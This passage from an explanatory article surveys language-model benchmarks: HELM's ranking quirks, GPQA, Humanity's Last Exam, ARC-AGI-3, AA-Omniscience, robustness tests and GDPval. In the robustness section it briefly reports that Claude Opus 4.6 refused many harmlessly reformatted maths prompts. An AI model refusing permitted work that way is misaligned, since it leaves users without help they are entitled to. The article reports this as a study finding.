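A more serious problem is that a model's rank can depend on which other models are in the comparison. Suppose model A beats model B in two of three scenarios, so their mean win rates are 0.67 and 0.33. If models C and D are added, and both rank below B in every scenario but above A in the third, A's mean win rate stays at 0.67 while B's rises to 0.78, which moves B ahead of A even though neither model's results have changed.

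| | Scenario 1 | Scenario 2 | Scenario 3 | Mean win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, against B alone | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.67 |
| B, against A alone | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.33 |
| A, with C and D added | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.67 |
| B, with C and D added | 0.67 | 0.67 | 1 | 0.78 |

B is now ahead of A, although neither model has changed and A still beats B in two out of three scenarios. B has gained from the addition of two models that it always beats.

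Perlitz, Bandel and colleagues (2023), in *Efficient Benchmarking (of Language Models)*, found this at the top of HELM's ranking. The first two models, one from OpenAI and one from Cohere, swapped places depending on whether the comparison included a smaller Cohere model. Perlitz and colleagues expect such cases to be common, because developers often release a model in several sizes. The smaller versions tend to have the same strengths as the largest but do slightly worse at everything, so the largest gains easy wins over them. A developer could exploit this by submitting many slightly worse copies of its own model.

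Perlitz and colleagues also tested how much the ranking depended on the choice of scenarios. They repeatedly drew sets of 16 from the original 16, with some scenarios repeated and others left out. The results varied enough that another equally reasonable set of scenarios would quite likely have changed both the ranking and the winner. The number of questions mattered much less, since a tenth of them gave nearly the same ranking. Someone with a fixed budget would therefore learn more from adding scenarios than from adding questions to each one.

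Averaging the scores themselves avoids the problem with added models, because A's and B's averages don't depend on which other models are included. However, a scenario in which scores vary widely can dominate the average. Some later HELM leaderboards, including Stanford CRFM's *HELM Arabic* (2025), switched to averaging scores anyway.

### Later leaderboards and the end of official updates

HELM grew into a family of leaderboards, and the two main general ones were narrower than the original. HELM Lite, from 2023, used fewer scenarios but added law, medicine and translation. HELM Capabilities, from 2025, used only five benchmarks, including MMLU-Pro and GPQA, and ranked models by their average score. Both based their rankings on accuracy or a similar measure of answer quality. Neither repeated the full grid of seven metrics, so a high rank on either is not evidence of good calibration or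 low toxicity.

MedHELM applied HELM's original approach to medicine. Its developers worked with clinicians to list medical tasks, then assembled benchmarks to cover them, which addressed one of the gaps that Liang and colleagues had named. MedHELM ranked models mainly on the quality of their answers and also compared what they cost to run.

The other metrics remained available in the software. Stanford CRFM's documentation, *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models (HELM)*, lists efficiency, bias and toxicity among them. Anyone who wants those results for a newer model can run the tests themselves.

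HELM entered maintenance mode on 1 June 2026. Under Stanford CRFM's *Maintenance Mode Policy*, volunteers look after the software as time allows, and the code and existing leaderboards stay online. The volunteers still accept code for notable new models and scenarios, but they will not add new features to the software or new evaluations to the leaderboards. The official rankings therefore leave out the leading models of late 2026, such as Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra. The policy also warns that some tests may stop working as companies withdraw old models or change how outside software connects to them.

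## How do newer tests measure reasoning and expert knowledge?

MMLU-Pro stopped separating the best models within about a year, so newer tests use tasks meant to stay hard for longer. Some consist of puzzles that models had already failed or questions that only specialists can answer, and others are games without instructions. The meaning of a high score depends partly on why the test is hard.

### Puzzles that models had failed

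BIG-Bench is a 2022 collection of more than 200 language tasks, and BIG-Bench Hard (BBH) is the subset on which models of the time did worse than people. *Invalid Logic, Equivalent Gains* (2023) explains that BBH's makers dropped every task on which the best reported model beat the average human rater. They also dropped tasks with no human score, too few examples, or answers that were hard to mark automatically. The remaining 23 tasks contain 6,511 questions, according to *How Reliable are Confidence Estimators for Large Reasoning Models?* (2026).

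In one task, the model has to evaluate a logical expression such as "not True or (True and False)", which is False. In another, it has to work out who ends up with what after people swap objects several times. The puzzles need little outside knowledge, but a slip at any step can give the wrong answer. GPT-3 and Google's PaLM could not beat the average rater on these tasks when they had to answer directly.

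By early 2025 the best models had saturated BBH. *BIG-Bench Extra Hard* (2025) replaced each task with a harder one that tests a similar skill. The skills include finding errors, reasoning about hypothetical cases and understanding long texts, as *Training Specialist Models without Reasoning Trajectories for Domain Expert Distillation* (2026) describes. The overall score is an adjusted form of the harmonic mean, which for n tasks with accuracies a₁ to aₙ is

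H = n/(1/a₁ + 1/a₂ + … + 1/aₙ)

One low score reduces a harmonic mean much more than an ordinary average. A model that scores 90%, 90% and 10% on three tasks has an average of 63% but a harmonic mean of about 25%, so it can't make up for a weak skill with strong ones.

The best general-purpose model scored 9.8% at launch, and the best model specialised in reasoning scored 44.8%. The first figure is a harmonic mean, which is lower than the ordinary average whenever results differ between tasks, so it is not the share of questions the model answered correctly. Both scores are from February 2025 and do not show how hard the test is for the models of late 2026.

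### Science questions that a web search doesn't answer

GPQA ("Graduate-Level Google-Proof Q&A") has 448 four-option questions in biology, physics and chemistry, written by specialists. *Sanity Checks for Long-Form Hallucination Detection* (2026) reports that skilled people from outside the relevant field scored 34%, although they could search the web freely and spent more than 30 minutes on average. It gives a score of 65% for people who had or were working towards a PhD in the field, or 74% after discounting problems that these experts identified afterwards.

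Correcting for guessing, as with MMLU, lowers the outsiders' score from 34% to 12% and the experts' from 65% to 53%. Outsiders therefore found few of the answers by searching, and nearly half the questions were too hard for even experts to answer reliably.

Most testers use a subset called GPQA Diamond, the 198 questions that both expert checkers got right and most outsiders got wrong. GPT-4 scored 39% on it, or 19% after the correction for guessing. The human scores from the full set are a poor comparison for Diamond, because the selection guarantees that the expert checkers did well and the outsiders did badly. A fair human baseline needs experts who had no part in the selection.

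The best models have since reached or exceeded human level on GPQA, according to Scale AI's *Humanity's Last Exam (Text Only)*, which no longer treats a good score as a strong sign of progress. In May 2026, *Sanity Checks for Long-Form Hallucination Detection* still described GPQA Diamond as useful for comparing leading models, but it has too few questions to separate models only a few points apart.

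### Humanity's Last Exam

The Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit, and Scale AI, a company that supplies training data, launched Humanity's Last Exam (HLE) in January 2025. They used AI models to filter out easy questions. *Humanity's Last Exam* (2025) describes 2,500 questions across dozens of subjects, each with a clear answer that is easy to check but hard to find quickly online. About a quarter are multiple choice and the rest need a short answer. The tasks include naming Jason's maternal great-grandfather in Greek mythology, translating ancient Palmyrene inscriptions and identifying tiny anatomical structures in birds.

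Nearly 1,000 specialists wrote the questions and competed for prizes, which Scale AI lists as $5,000 for each of the top 50 questions and $500 for each of the next 500. Live Science's *Acing this new AI exam* (2026) reports more than 70,000 attempted submissions. The organisers automatically rejected any question that the AI models answered correctly. That left about 13,000, which expert reviewers helped reduce to 2,500.

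The organisers also compared models' answers with and without a search tool. If a model got a question right only with search, a person checked how easy the answer was to find, and the organisers removed the question if the answer was too easy to find. They keep another set of questions private to check whether models do suspiciously well on the public ones.

When the exam launched, GPT-4o scored 2.7%, Claude 3.5 Sonnet 4.1% and OpenAI's o1 about 8%, according to SciTechDaily's *Don't Panic Yet* (2026). These scores were low partly by design. The models used to filter the questions had already failed them once, so they could gain marks mainly by answering differently the second time. The makers thought it plausible that models would pass 50% by the end of 2025, but in mid-February 2026 the record was still just short of that, at 48.4%, held by Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think. Live Science puts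 human experts at around 90% in their own fields, but no single person could reach that across the whole exam.

HLE-Diamond, from October 2026, is a cleaned-up version of HLE with 1,000 questions. Its makers class half of them as reasoning and half as knowledge. The table shows the first results from Artificial Analysis (2026), which tested the models without tools.

| | Overall | Reasoning | Knowledge |
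|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 68% | 78% | 58% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 64% | 78% | 50% |

The two models tied on reasoning, so Opus 5.5's whole lead came from the knowledge questions. Each half has 500 questions, which puts the standard error of the 20-point gap between Opus 5.5's two scores at about 3 points, so chance doesn't explain the gap. But it might exist only because the makers chose harder knowledge questions. The scores can't be compared with the 48.4% from February, because the makers removed or revised many of the original questions.

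### Games without instructions

ARC-AGI is a series of tests that people without special training find easy. The AI researcher François Chollet started it in 2019, and the ARC Prize Foundation now runs it. In the first two versions, a model sees a few pairs of coloured grids and must work out the rule that turns one grid in each pair into the other, then apply it to a new grid. *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026) reports that scores on the first version stayed below 20% until 2024. By November 2026, GPT-6.2 had scored 98.5% on the first version and 95.8% on the second, according to ARC Prize's *Results*.

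ARC-AGI-3, from March 2026, replaced the grids with turn-based games. Nobody tells the model the rules or the goal, so it has to try actions, see what changes and work out how to win. The score also depends on how many actions the model needs. The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* gives the formula for a level that a person finishes in h actions and a model in m:

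level score = (h/m)², up to a maximum of 1

If a person needs 10 actions to finish a level, a model that needs 20 gets 25% for that level, and one that needs 100 gets 1%. A low score can therefore come from failing most levels or from using many more actions than a person to finish them. A model that finished every level with 3.6 times as many actions as the person would score about 7.8%, the score GPT-5.6 Sol got in July 2026.

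Scores rose from almost nothing to the maximum in about eight months.

| 2026 | Model | Standard setup | With the provider's memory features |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 0.37% | |
| Spring | GPT-5.5 | 0.43% | |
| July | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% | |
| July | Claude Opus 5 | 30.2% | |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| November | Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | 97.7% |
| November | GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |

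The two columns differ in what a model can retain. In the standard setup, it keeps only the notes it writes down. The other setup also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between moves and condenses long histories. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) had argued for these features in July, after GPT-5.6 Sol's low score. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* reports that Chollet accepted general-purpose settings available to all of a provider's customers but ruled out software built specifically for the benchmark.

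ARC Prize now publishes results from two setups, and the ranking can differ between them. Faisal (2026) reports in *ARC Prize 2026* that Fable 5.2 leads in the standard setup, but GPT-6.2 Astra has a perfect score in the other.

News coverage often compared GPT-6 Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, which overstated the progress because the setups differed. TNW acknowledged in *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* that it had made this mistake. In the standard setup, the score rose from 7.8% to 62.7%, still a large gain in under two months.

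ARC Prize tested about 500 members of the public to set the human baseline. As a group they solved every game, but each person may not have solved all of them. According to The Decoder, the baseline at launch was the second-best of ten first-time players. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* instead compares the model with the median player who finished each level, which is an easier standard. With the memory features, GPT-6 Astra needed fewer actions than that player on 96% of levels.

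### Scoring knowledge and guessing separately

On all these exams, guessing can't lower a model's score. AA-Omniscience, a test of factual knowledge from Artificial Analysis, penalises wrong answers and lets a model decline to answer. The current version has 3,000 open questions on 42 topics, including law, health and software engineering.

Suppose three models can each answer 40 of 100 questions correctly without guessing. Model A guesses on the other 60, Model B guesses on 30 of them, and Model C responds "I don't know" to all 60. One guess in ten is right.

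| | Right | Wrong | Declined | Accuracy | Hallucination rate | Net score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 46 | 54 | 0 | 46% | 100% | −8 |
| B | 43 | 27 | 30 | 43% | 47% | 16 |
| C | 40 | 0 | 60 | 40% | 0% | 40 |

A ranks first on accuracy, although it has no more knowledge than the others and gives 54 wrong answers. C ranks first on the net score, which subtracts wrong answers from right ones. The hallucination rate is the number of wrong answers as a share of all questions the model did not get right.

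A guess with probability q of being right adds q to the expected number of correct answers, so guessing never lowers a model's expected accuracy. The same guess changes the expected net score by q − (1 − q), or 2q − 1, which is positive only when q is above one half. A model therefore gets the best expected net score by answering only when it is more likely to be right than wrong.

When the test came out in November 2025, GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4 had the highest accuracy, at 39%. But *AA-Omniscience* (2025) reports hallucination rates of 81% for GPT-5 and 64% for Grok 4. GPT-5 therefore gave wrong answers to about 49% of all questions, more than it answered correctly. Only three leading models had a net score above zero.

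In October 2026, Artificial Analysis reported that Claude Opus 5.5 had the top net score on the current version, at 48. A low hallucination rate alone doesn't make a model useful, because a model that declined every question would have a rate of zero. For someone who can't check the answers, though, the rate may matter more than a few points of accuracy.

### Do these tests separate reasoning from recall?

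AA-Omniscience mostly tests recall, while BBH and ARC-AGI need little specialised knowledge. GPQA and HLE test both knowledge and reasoning. When non-experts can't find an answer online, that shows the question needs expertise, but a model may have absorbed that expertise from textbooks and papers. Even a question labelled "reasoning" may have a standard method that a model has practised many times.

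Supporters of hard exams can reply that this mixture is also what makes a human expert, and that nobody can answer thousands of unpublished questions in dozens of subjects by memorisation alone. Scale AI describes HLE as a test of both depth of reasoning and breadth of knowledge. The company says a high score would show expert-level performance on questions with fixed answers, but not the ability to do research independently.

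Some results suggest that scores on these exams track broader ability. In October 2026 Opus 5.5 led both HLE-Diamond and FrontierCode, a test of making changes to real software. GPT-6 Astra came second on HLE-Diamond and first on two tests of scientific work. The match is imperfect, however, as the Chinese model Kimi K3.1 Pro scored only 37% on HLE-Diamond but came first on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of technical tasks on a computer.

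Chollet thinks such exams mostly reward skills a model has already learned. Alberto, in *OpenAI GPT-5.6*, quotes his contrast between "fluid" and "crystallized" intelligence. ARC Prize accordingly defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as the ability to acquire any skill a person can, just as efficiently. On this view, training a model on more chemistry can raise its exam score without making it any better at learning something new.

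The best evidence for Chollet's view came in spring 2026. Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 scored roughly 40–50% on HLE but only 0.37% and 0.25% on ARC-AGI-3, where untrained people did well. The scoring formula penalizes slow play, but slowness alone would not produce scores that low, so the models must have failed most levels. The Decoder's *Even the latest AI models make three systematic reasoning errors* describes how models of the time misidentified new games as old ones such as Tetris. GPT-5.5 misidentified a game about combining keys as the brick-breaking game Breakout and wasted its actions as a result.

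By autumn that gap had closed for the leading models. ARC Prize had expected people to keep needing fewer actions than AI, but they had no such advantage over GPT-6 Astra. The foundation calls the result meaningful progress towards generalisation but not AGI, because the games are small and have fixed rules and goals, unlike the real world. It is planning ARC-AGI-4 for early 2027, with tasks that require new ideas.

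The rapid rise may mean that models have become better at learning in general, or that developers have trained them on many similar games. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) warns that earlier versions of the test became vulnerable as training data expanded to target them. Faisal reports that a model with 76 million parameters, trained from scratch, scored 35.69% on the public leaderboard for ARC-AGI-2. A model that small has very little general ability, so training on the right kind of puzzle can evidently produce a fair score.

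GPT-6 Astra still had to discover the rules of each game, so training on similar games would not fully explain its results. ARC Prize found that the model wrote compact notes on how the objects in a game behaved and used them to plan ahead. That looks like reasoning by any ordinary standard, even if practice made the model better at it. The ARC-AGI-3 scores are good evidence that the best models can now learn the rules of an unfamiliar game, but weaker evidence that they learn equally well in settings very different from games.

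Success on hard tests also doesn't guarantee success on easy ones. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) gave models 544 questions that people find simple, such as how many mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The top five models got 96–98% right on a single try. When they had to be right every time, across repeated attempts and closely related questions, their average fell to 85.8%. Nearly three-quarters of the wrong answers came from misreading images, and extra reasoning helped much less with those than with text.

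## Do scores hold up when wording, format or language changes?

A benchmark normally presents each question in one form. Users make typos, phrase the same request in different ways and write in many languages, so a score on tidy English questions may overstate how well a model will do for them. A model is robust if its answers stay correct when such details change. Researchers test robustness by altering a benchmark's questions and running it again.

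### Worst-case accuracy

HELM has a strict measure of robustness. Liang and colleagues altered each question with small, natural changes such as common misspellings and different capitalisation, then counted the lowest mark the model got on any version. If s(i, v) is the mark for version v of question i, and the test has n questions, then

robust accuracy = (1/n) × Σᵢ minᵥ s(i, v)

Suppose a test has ten questions, each in its original form and with a typo.

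| Number of questions | Original | With a typo | Lowest mark |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | right | right | 1 |
| 2 | right | wrong | 0 |
| 2 | wrong | wrong | 0 |

The model scores 80% on the original questions, but its robust accuracy is 60%. If the typo had also turned the last two answers from wrong to right, the model would have scored 80% on both sets of questions, but its robust accuracy would still be 60%. Worst-case scoring detects unstable answers that cancel out in an average.

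Robust accuracy also tends to fall as a test adds versions. A model with an independent 95% chance of being right on each version would get both of two versions right 90% of the time, but all of 24 versions right 29% of the time. Robustness scores are therefore hard to compare between tests that use different numbers of versions.

A model that answers "yes" to everything is perfectly stable, so a test must also check that answers change when they should. Contrast sets do this by making a small edit that should change the answer. For instance, replacing "gripping" with "tedious" in a film review should turn the verdict from positive to negative. HELM used contrast sets for only two scenarios, film reviews and yes-or-no questions about a passage, because few datasets had them. On the film reviews, the accuracy of GLM, one of the best models at that task, dropped by more than 8%.

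HELM's fairness metric simulates dialect by replacing individual words. This can't reproduce every difference between two groups' writing, so Liang and colleagues also tested models on real tweets. Meta's OPT-175B predicted tweets in African American English worse than tweets in White English, at 2.114 bits per byte compared with 1.506 (lower is better).

### Large drops in 2022

Some models in HELM's first results were very fragile. For example, the 530-billion-parameter model from Microsoft and Nvidia had the third-highest accuracy on NarrativeQA, a set of questions about stories, at 72.6%, but its robust accuracy was 38.9%.

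OPT-175B did even worse at detecting toxic comments. In the worst case, its accuracy fell from 51.3% to 8.8% on comments that mentioned Black people and from 50.8% to 24.3% on those that mentioned White people. The model was already close to chance on this two-way choice, so it had little basis for its answers and small changes could easily flip them, but that doesn't explain why accuracy fell so much more on comments that mentioned Black people.

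The format of a question could matter as much as its wording. On HellaSwag, OPT-175B scored 79.1% when each possible ending of a passage had its own prompt, but 30.2%, barely above chance, when a single prompt listed all the endings in multiple-choice format. The second prompt also included five solved examples, so the layout was not the only difference. Still, the model could evidently recognise good endings, even though it did badly in the multiple-choice format.

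### Does robustness come with competence?

These failures may have come more from hard tasks and weak models than from a separate flaw. Ashury-Tahan, Gera and colleagues (2026), in *Robustness as an Emergent Property of Task Performance*, argue that models become robust on a task as they master it. They tested nine open-weight models, which anyone can download, on 100 questions from each of six datasets. The datasets ranged from film reviews, where the models averaged 97%, to GPQA, where they averaged 45%.

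Each question appeared in 24 versions, which combined two prompt wordings, either two or four solved examples, three formatting conditions (one with no added noise), and two settings for how randomly the model chooses its words. A model counted as robust on a question only if it gave the same answer to all 24 versions.

Accuracy explained 92.4% of the variation in robustness across model-dataset pairs. On film reviews, where every model scored between 95% and 97%, robustness ranged from 81% to 94%. If errors had fallen at random across questions and versions, robustness would have been only 33% to 54%. Ashury-Tahan and colleagues found a similar pattern in ToRR, a benchmark of questions about tables, where accuracy and robustness correlated at 0.91 across datasets.

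The comparison with random errors treats all questions as equally hard, so beating the random figure mainly shows that errors cluster on certain questions. For example, a model that always got the same 95 of 100 reviews right and the same five wrong would have 95% accuracy and perfect consistency.

A model can also get a high robustness score by failing consistently. On one set of financial questions in ToRR, the small model Llama 3.1 8B had the highest robustness score, 0.63, with an accuracy of 4%. The robustness score is based on how much a model's marks vary, and this model's marks were nearly always zero.

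The 92.4% figure also covers datasets of very different difficulty, and models can differ widely in consistency on the same dataset even when their accuracy is similar. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b were within a point of each other in accuracy on yes-or-no reading questions, at around 94%, but the larger model was consistent on 78% of the questions and the smaller on 56%.

Ashury-Tahan and colleagues suggest that researchers could put less effort into measuring robustness separately. Their results support the idea that models are usually more robust on tasks they do well, but give weaker support for dropping robustness tests, especially since the experiments used only light changes and no closed models.

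*Brittlebench* (Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026) included two closed models, Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5. It altered questions from six multiple-choice benchmarks, including MMLU and GPQA. For each type of change, the study recorded the largest drop in score that any single change caused. For changes to words, such as typos and missing spaces, this drop averaged 6.5 points for Claude, 9.3 for GPT-5 and 9.4 for Llama 3.1 8B, a far weaker model.

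More capable models had a much larger advantage when prompts were padded with quotation marks, spaces or blank lines. Llama 3.1 8B lost 21.6 points, compared with 1.9 for Claude and 0.8 for GPT-5. GPT-5 ran with minimal reasoning, so it might have handled both kinds of change better in normal use.

Romanou and colleagues also calculated how much of the variation in a model's marks comes from changes to the prompt:

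total variance = variance between questions + average variance within questions

In the ten-question example above, the model gets 14 of the 20 versions right, or 70%, so the total variance is 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21. Only the two questions with one right and one wrong answer vary between versions. Each has a variance of 0.25 and the other eight have none, so the average over all ten questions is 0.05. Changes to the prompt account for 0.05/0.21, or about 24%, of the total variance.

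That share was roughly half for most of the open-weight models and more than a quarter for the closed ones, but it doesn't measure how often a model fails. Suppose a model always gets 98 of 100 questions right and gets the other two right in half their versions. It is unstable on only 2% of questions, but the prompt's share of the variance is about 50%. Romanou and colleagues similarly attribute the high share on MMLU and GPQA to saturation, where few real differences in difficulty remain and sensitivity to wording therefore makes up more of the variance.

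Small drops in score can still affect how models rank. A single type of change altered the order of the six open-weight models in 63% of cases, although this counts even a swap between two models with nearly equal scores.

### Which changes still cause failures?

Newer models' scores in English mostly hold up when the answer options are reordered. *AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score* (2026) tested models on 1,037 questions from the US law school admission test. GPT-5 scored 98.8% with the options in their original order and 98.7% after shuffling. The leading models changed between 0.5% and 6.2% of their answers. Small models changed 25–30%, but their gains and losses roughly cancelled out, so their scores also looked stable.

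In one exception, *Medmarks* (2026) found that the scores of xAI's Grok 4 on a small medical test varied widely when the answer options were reordered. Repeating the test with the options in the same order produced less variation, so randomness in the model's answers did not fully explain the result.

The evidence that changing names and numbers lowers scores is weaker than early reports suggested. GSM-Symbolic contains 50 variants of each of 100 school mathematics problems, with new names and numbers. The 25 models in the original study generally did worse on the variants, which the researchers took as a sign that models could not really reason. *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest* (Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez, 2026) retested 20 of these models and found a statistically significant change in only eight. The variants also contained larger numbers, and after accounting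 for this, the change remained significant in only four. These were older models with under 30 billion parameters, so little can be concluded about current ones from these results.

Renaming variables should matter even less, because it doesn't change the arithmetic. Hao, Zhai and Wan (2025) tested this in *An Investigation of Robustness of LLMs in Mathematical Reasoning*, using 1,051 problems from the Putnam, a university mathematics competition. Across 18 models, renaming variables lowered accuracy only slightly. Accuracy fell much more when a problem had a new setting and a new answer but could be solved the same way.

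The second result is harder to interpret, because the same plan can require harder algebra in the altered problem. One problem asks for the best proportions of a buoy made of a cylinder and two cones. The original answer is (2/5)√5, but the altered version requires solving a cubic equation. A model that fails may not have found the plan, or may just have made a mistake in the longer calculation.

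Other tests found larger effects from renaming. *How Robustly do LLMs Understand Execution Semantics?* (2026) asked models to predict what short programs would do. GPT-5.2's accuracy fell from 99.2% to 75.8% when the variables were renamed, while the smaller GPT-5 Nano's fell only from 97.2% to 93.9%. Google's Gemini 3 Pro matched GPT-5.2 on the original programs and scored higher on the altered ones.

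GPT-5.6, a more recent model, also lost accuracy when *The Marathon of Scientific Reasoning* (2026) changed the variables and symbols in multi-turn scientific problems. Its score fell from 89.4% to 80.1% on one of four measures and by about two to five points on the others.

Typos still lower scores. In *Lexical Perturbations Disrupt LLM Reasoning*, Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) altered a tenth of the words by replacing one letter in each with a neighbouring key. Across four benchmarks, GPT-5.4's score fell from 90.8% to 81.5% without extended reasoning and from 90.5% to 75.8% with it. The test used 100 questions per benchmark, which is enough to show that typos lower scores but not to establish that reasoning makes the drop larger.

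Zhu and colleagues attribute the problem to how models split text into tokens. A misspelt word breaks into unusual tokens, which draw the model's attention away from the rest of the question. Adding "um" or "you know" lengthens the prompt without breaking up words, and it barely hurt performance.

Some of the typos, however, changed the problem being asked. In a further test, Zhu and colleagues swapped neighbouring characters in mathematics problems that smaller models had solved. The models then failed 77% of the time when a swap hit a number and 33% of the time otherwise. Turning 48 into 84 creates a different problem, and a model that solves it correctly is marked wrong. Part of the measured fragility therefore comes from the test, although letter swaps also caused failures.

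Much stranger changes can be easier for the best models. In *Robust Reasoning Benchmark*, Golikov, Opryshko and colleagues (2026) rewrote competition mathematics problems in 13 ways, such as reversing the words or laying out the text in a zigzag, and explained how to decode each one. GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro largely coped, while some open-weight models lost up to 54% of their accuracy on average. Claude Opus 4.6 refused many of the altered prompts, so its results are weak evidence of its ability.

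Models are less reliable when a change makes a question impossible to answer. *Measuring Stability and Failure Behavior in Language Models Under Structured Perturbations* (Golsefid, 2026) expanded the 100 problems behind GSM-Symbolic into 4,473 tests for four models from 2024 and 2025. The stronger models handled rewording, typos and new formatting well. But all four did poorly on problems with an impossible premise, often calculating an answer instead of pointing out the impossibility. They also lost accuracy when a problem came with conflicting instructions, such as a hint to use the wrong operation. Following such a hint may not always be a mistake, since users sometimes change their minds partway through a request.

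All these tests predate GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2, but they show that models near the top of ordinary benchmarks were still sensitive to wording in 2026. The sensitivity varied a lot with the kind of change.

### Translated tests and native tests

Researchers can extend a benchmark to another language by translating it or by building a new version from local material. Translation lets them compare scores on the same questions, so if the translation is good, a lower score is evidence that the model handles the new language less well. But MMLU's questions on US foreign policy still test knowledge of the United States when translated into Arabic, and that may not be what an Arabic speaker needs from a model.

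The seven benchmarks in Stanford CRFM's HELM Arabic include a version of MMLU translated by humans and ArabicMMLU, which takes its questions from school exams in North Africa, the Levant and the Gulf. ArabicMMLU is a better test of regional knowledge, but a model's score on it can't be compared directly with its English MMLU score because the questions are different.

Arabic.AI helped produce the leaderboard, and its model, LLM-X, came first overall. LLM-X led on six of the seven benchmarks, including translated MMLU, but not on ArabicMMLU, which may suggest that the two tests measure different things. However, a software bug had left out the passages that some ArabicMMLU questions referred to. Stanford CRFM fixed it in June 2026, which changed some scores slightly.

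A model whose scores are robust in English can be less robust in other languages. Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *On the Position Bias of Large Language Models*, tested models on MMLU in English and on MMMLU, OpenAI's translated version, in four other languages. They put the correct answer at A for every question, then at B, then C, then D, and compared the scores. The table shows the gap in points between the best and worst positions. The models could write out their steps but did not use their extended reasoning modes.

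| | English | Spanish | Arabic | Japanese | Chinese |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 5.1 | 20.1 | 12.8 | 19.9 | 19.5 |
| Qwen3-32B | 2.9 | 3.5 | 29.5 | 3.7 | 2.6 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 3.4 | 6.7 | 9.0 | 12.4 | 7.6 |
| DeepSeek-V4 | 1.5 | 1.6 | 3.2 | 3.4 | 2.2 |
| GPT-5.2 | 3.6 | 4.1 | 6.0 | 6.0 | 20.8 |

Each translated test used 1,425 questions, so gaps of two or three points could be chance, but the larger ones could not. GPT-5.2's 20.8-point gap in Chinese stands out because its gaps in the other languages were at most 6.0 points, and DeepSeek-V4 had almost no gap in Chinese. An ordinary benchmark would not show this weakness because it spreads the correct answers across the four positions and reports the average.

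DeepSeek-V3.2 was much less sensitive to the position of the answer with its reasoning mode on, and Li and colleagues describe reasoning models as nearly immune to this effect. HELM Arabic turned reasoning off where possible and excluded models that always reason, so its rankings are a poor guide to how well reasoning models work in Arabic.

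## Can benchmarks measure professional work as well as professional knowledge?

Questions on the bar exam, which American lawyers usually have to pass before they can practise, supply the facts needed to answer them. A lawyer drafting a contract has to find out what the client needs, gather the facts from emails and earlier agreements, choose the clauses and produce a document that both sides can sign. One wrong clause can make the contract useless. MMLU's professional subjects test only the ability to answer exam questions. Since 2025, researchers have built benchmarks in which models have to produce the finished work.

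### Comparing a model's work with a professional's

OpenAI's *GDPval* takes its tasks from 44 occupations. To choose them, Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025) started with the nine sectors that each contribute more than 5% of US GDP. Within each sector, they took the occupations with the highest total wages, counting only those in which at least 60% of the tasks are digital. People in the 44 occupations together earn about $3 trillion a year.

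Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience then wrote 1,320 tasks based on their own work. Each task has a request, often with reference files, and a deliverable, such as a slide deck, a spreadsheet or an engineering design. Half the tasks take a professional four hours or more.

Experts marked the models on 220 of these tasks, five from each occupation. An expert in the occupation reads the request, looks at unlabelled deliverables from a model and a human professional, and ranks them. Each model did every task three times and three experts judged each attempt, which makes nine comparisons per task and 1,980 per model. The main score is

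win-or-tie rate = (wins + ties)/(wins + ties + losses)

If a model wins three of the nine comparisons on a task, ties one and loses five, its rate for that task is 4/9, or 44%. Ties count as much as wins, so two equally good workers who tied a tenth of the time would each score 55% rather than 50%.

Claude Opus 4.1 had the highest rate in the first results, at 47.6%, close to the professionals but behind them. The standard error would be 1.1 points if all 1,980 comparisons were independent. But each task had nine comparisons, which may not be independent of each other, so the standard error could be as high as 3.4 points.

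The win rate combines several qualities that a client might value differently. Claude did especially well on formatting and layout, while GPT-5 was better at following instructions and calculating correctly. A prompt that told GPT-5 to check its work more carefully, especially the formatting, raised its win rate by about five points. The comparisons were not perfectly blind, because the models had recognisable styles and Grok occasionally referred to itself by name.

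Patwardhan and colleagues also estimated how much time a model could save. Suppose an expert asks a model for a deliverable, reviews it, and does the whole task personally if the result isn't good enough. The expected time is

T = M + R + (1 − w)H

where M is the model's time, R the time for the review, w the model's win rate and H the expert's time without help. On average, experts needed 404 minutes to do a task and 109 to review a deliverable. GPT-5 took about 4.5 minutes and had a win rate of 39.0%, so T is 4.5 + 109 + 0.61 × 404, or about 360 minutes. GPT-5 worked 90 times as fast as the expert, but using it would cut the total time by only 11%. With GPT-4o, which won 12.5% of the time, the total rises to about 464 minutes, and the expert would do better to work alone.

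OpenAI reported much higher rates for later models, such as 70.9% for GPT-5.2 Thinking in December 2025. OpenAI now also uses an internal successor, GDPval v2, with longer projects in consulting, finance and design. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra scored 6.2 points higher on GDPval v2 than GPT-6 Astra. This difference is evidence of progress, but it doesn't by itself show how either model compares with a professional.

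Artificial Analysis used its own version of GDPval in its index from January 2026 until October, when it removed the test. It gave no reason in its list of removed tests, but emphasised in its announcement that 60% of the new index relies on private questions or answers. Anyone can download GDPval's 220 tasks, but that can't be the whole explanation because the index still includes some public tests.

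### Written criteria, simulated projects and freelance jobs

A marker can check one piece of work against a list of written criteria, called a rubric, instead of comparing two pieces. In OpenAI's HealthBench, doctors wrote the criteria for responses to health questions, and a model marks the responses. Artificial Analysis reports HealthBench and a version called HealthBench Professional separately from its index.

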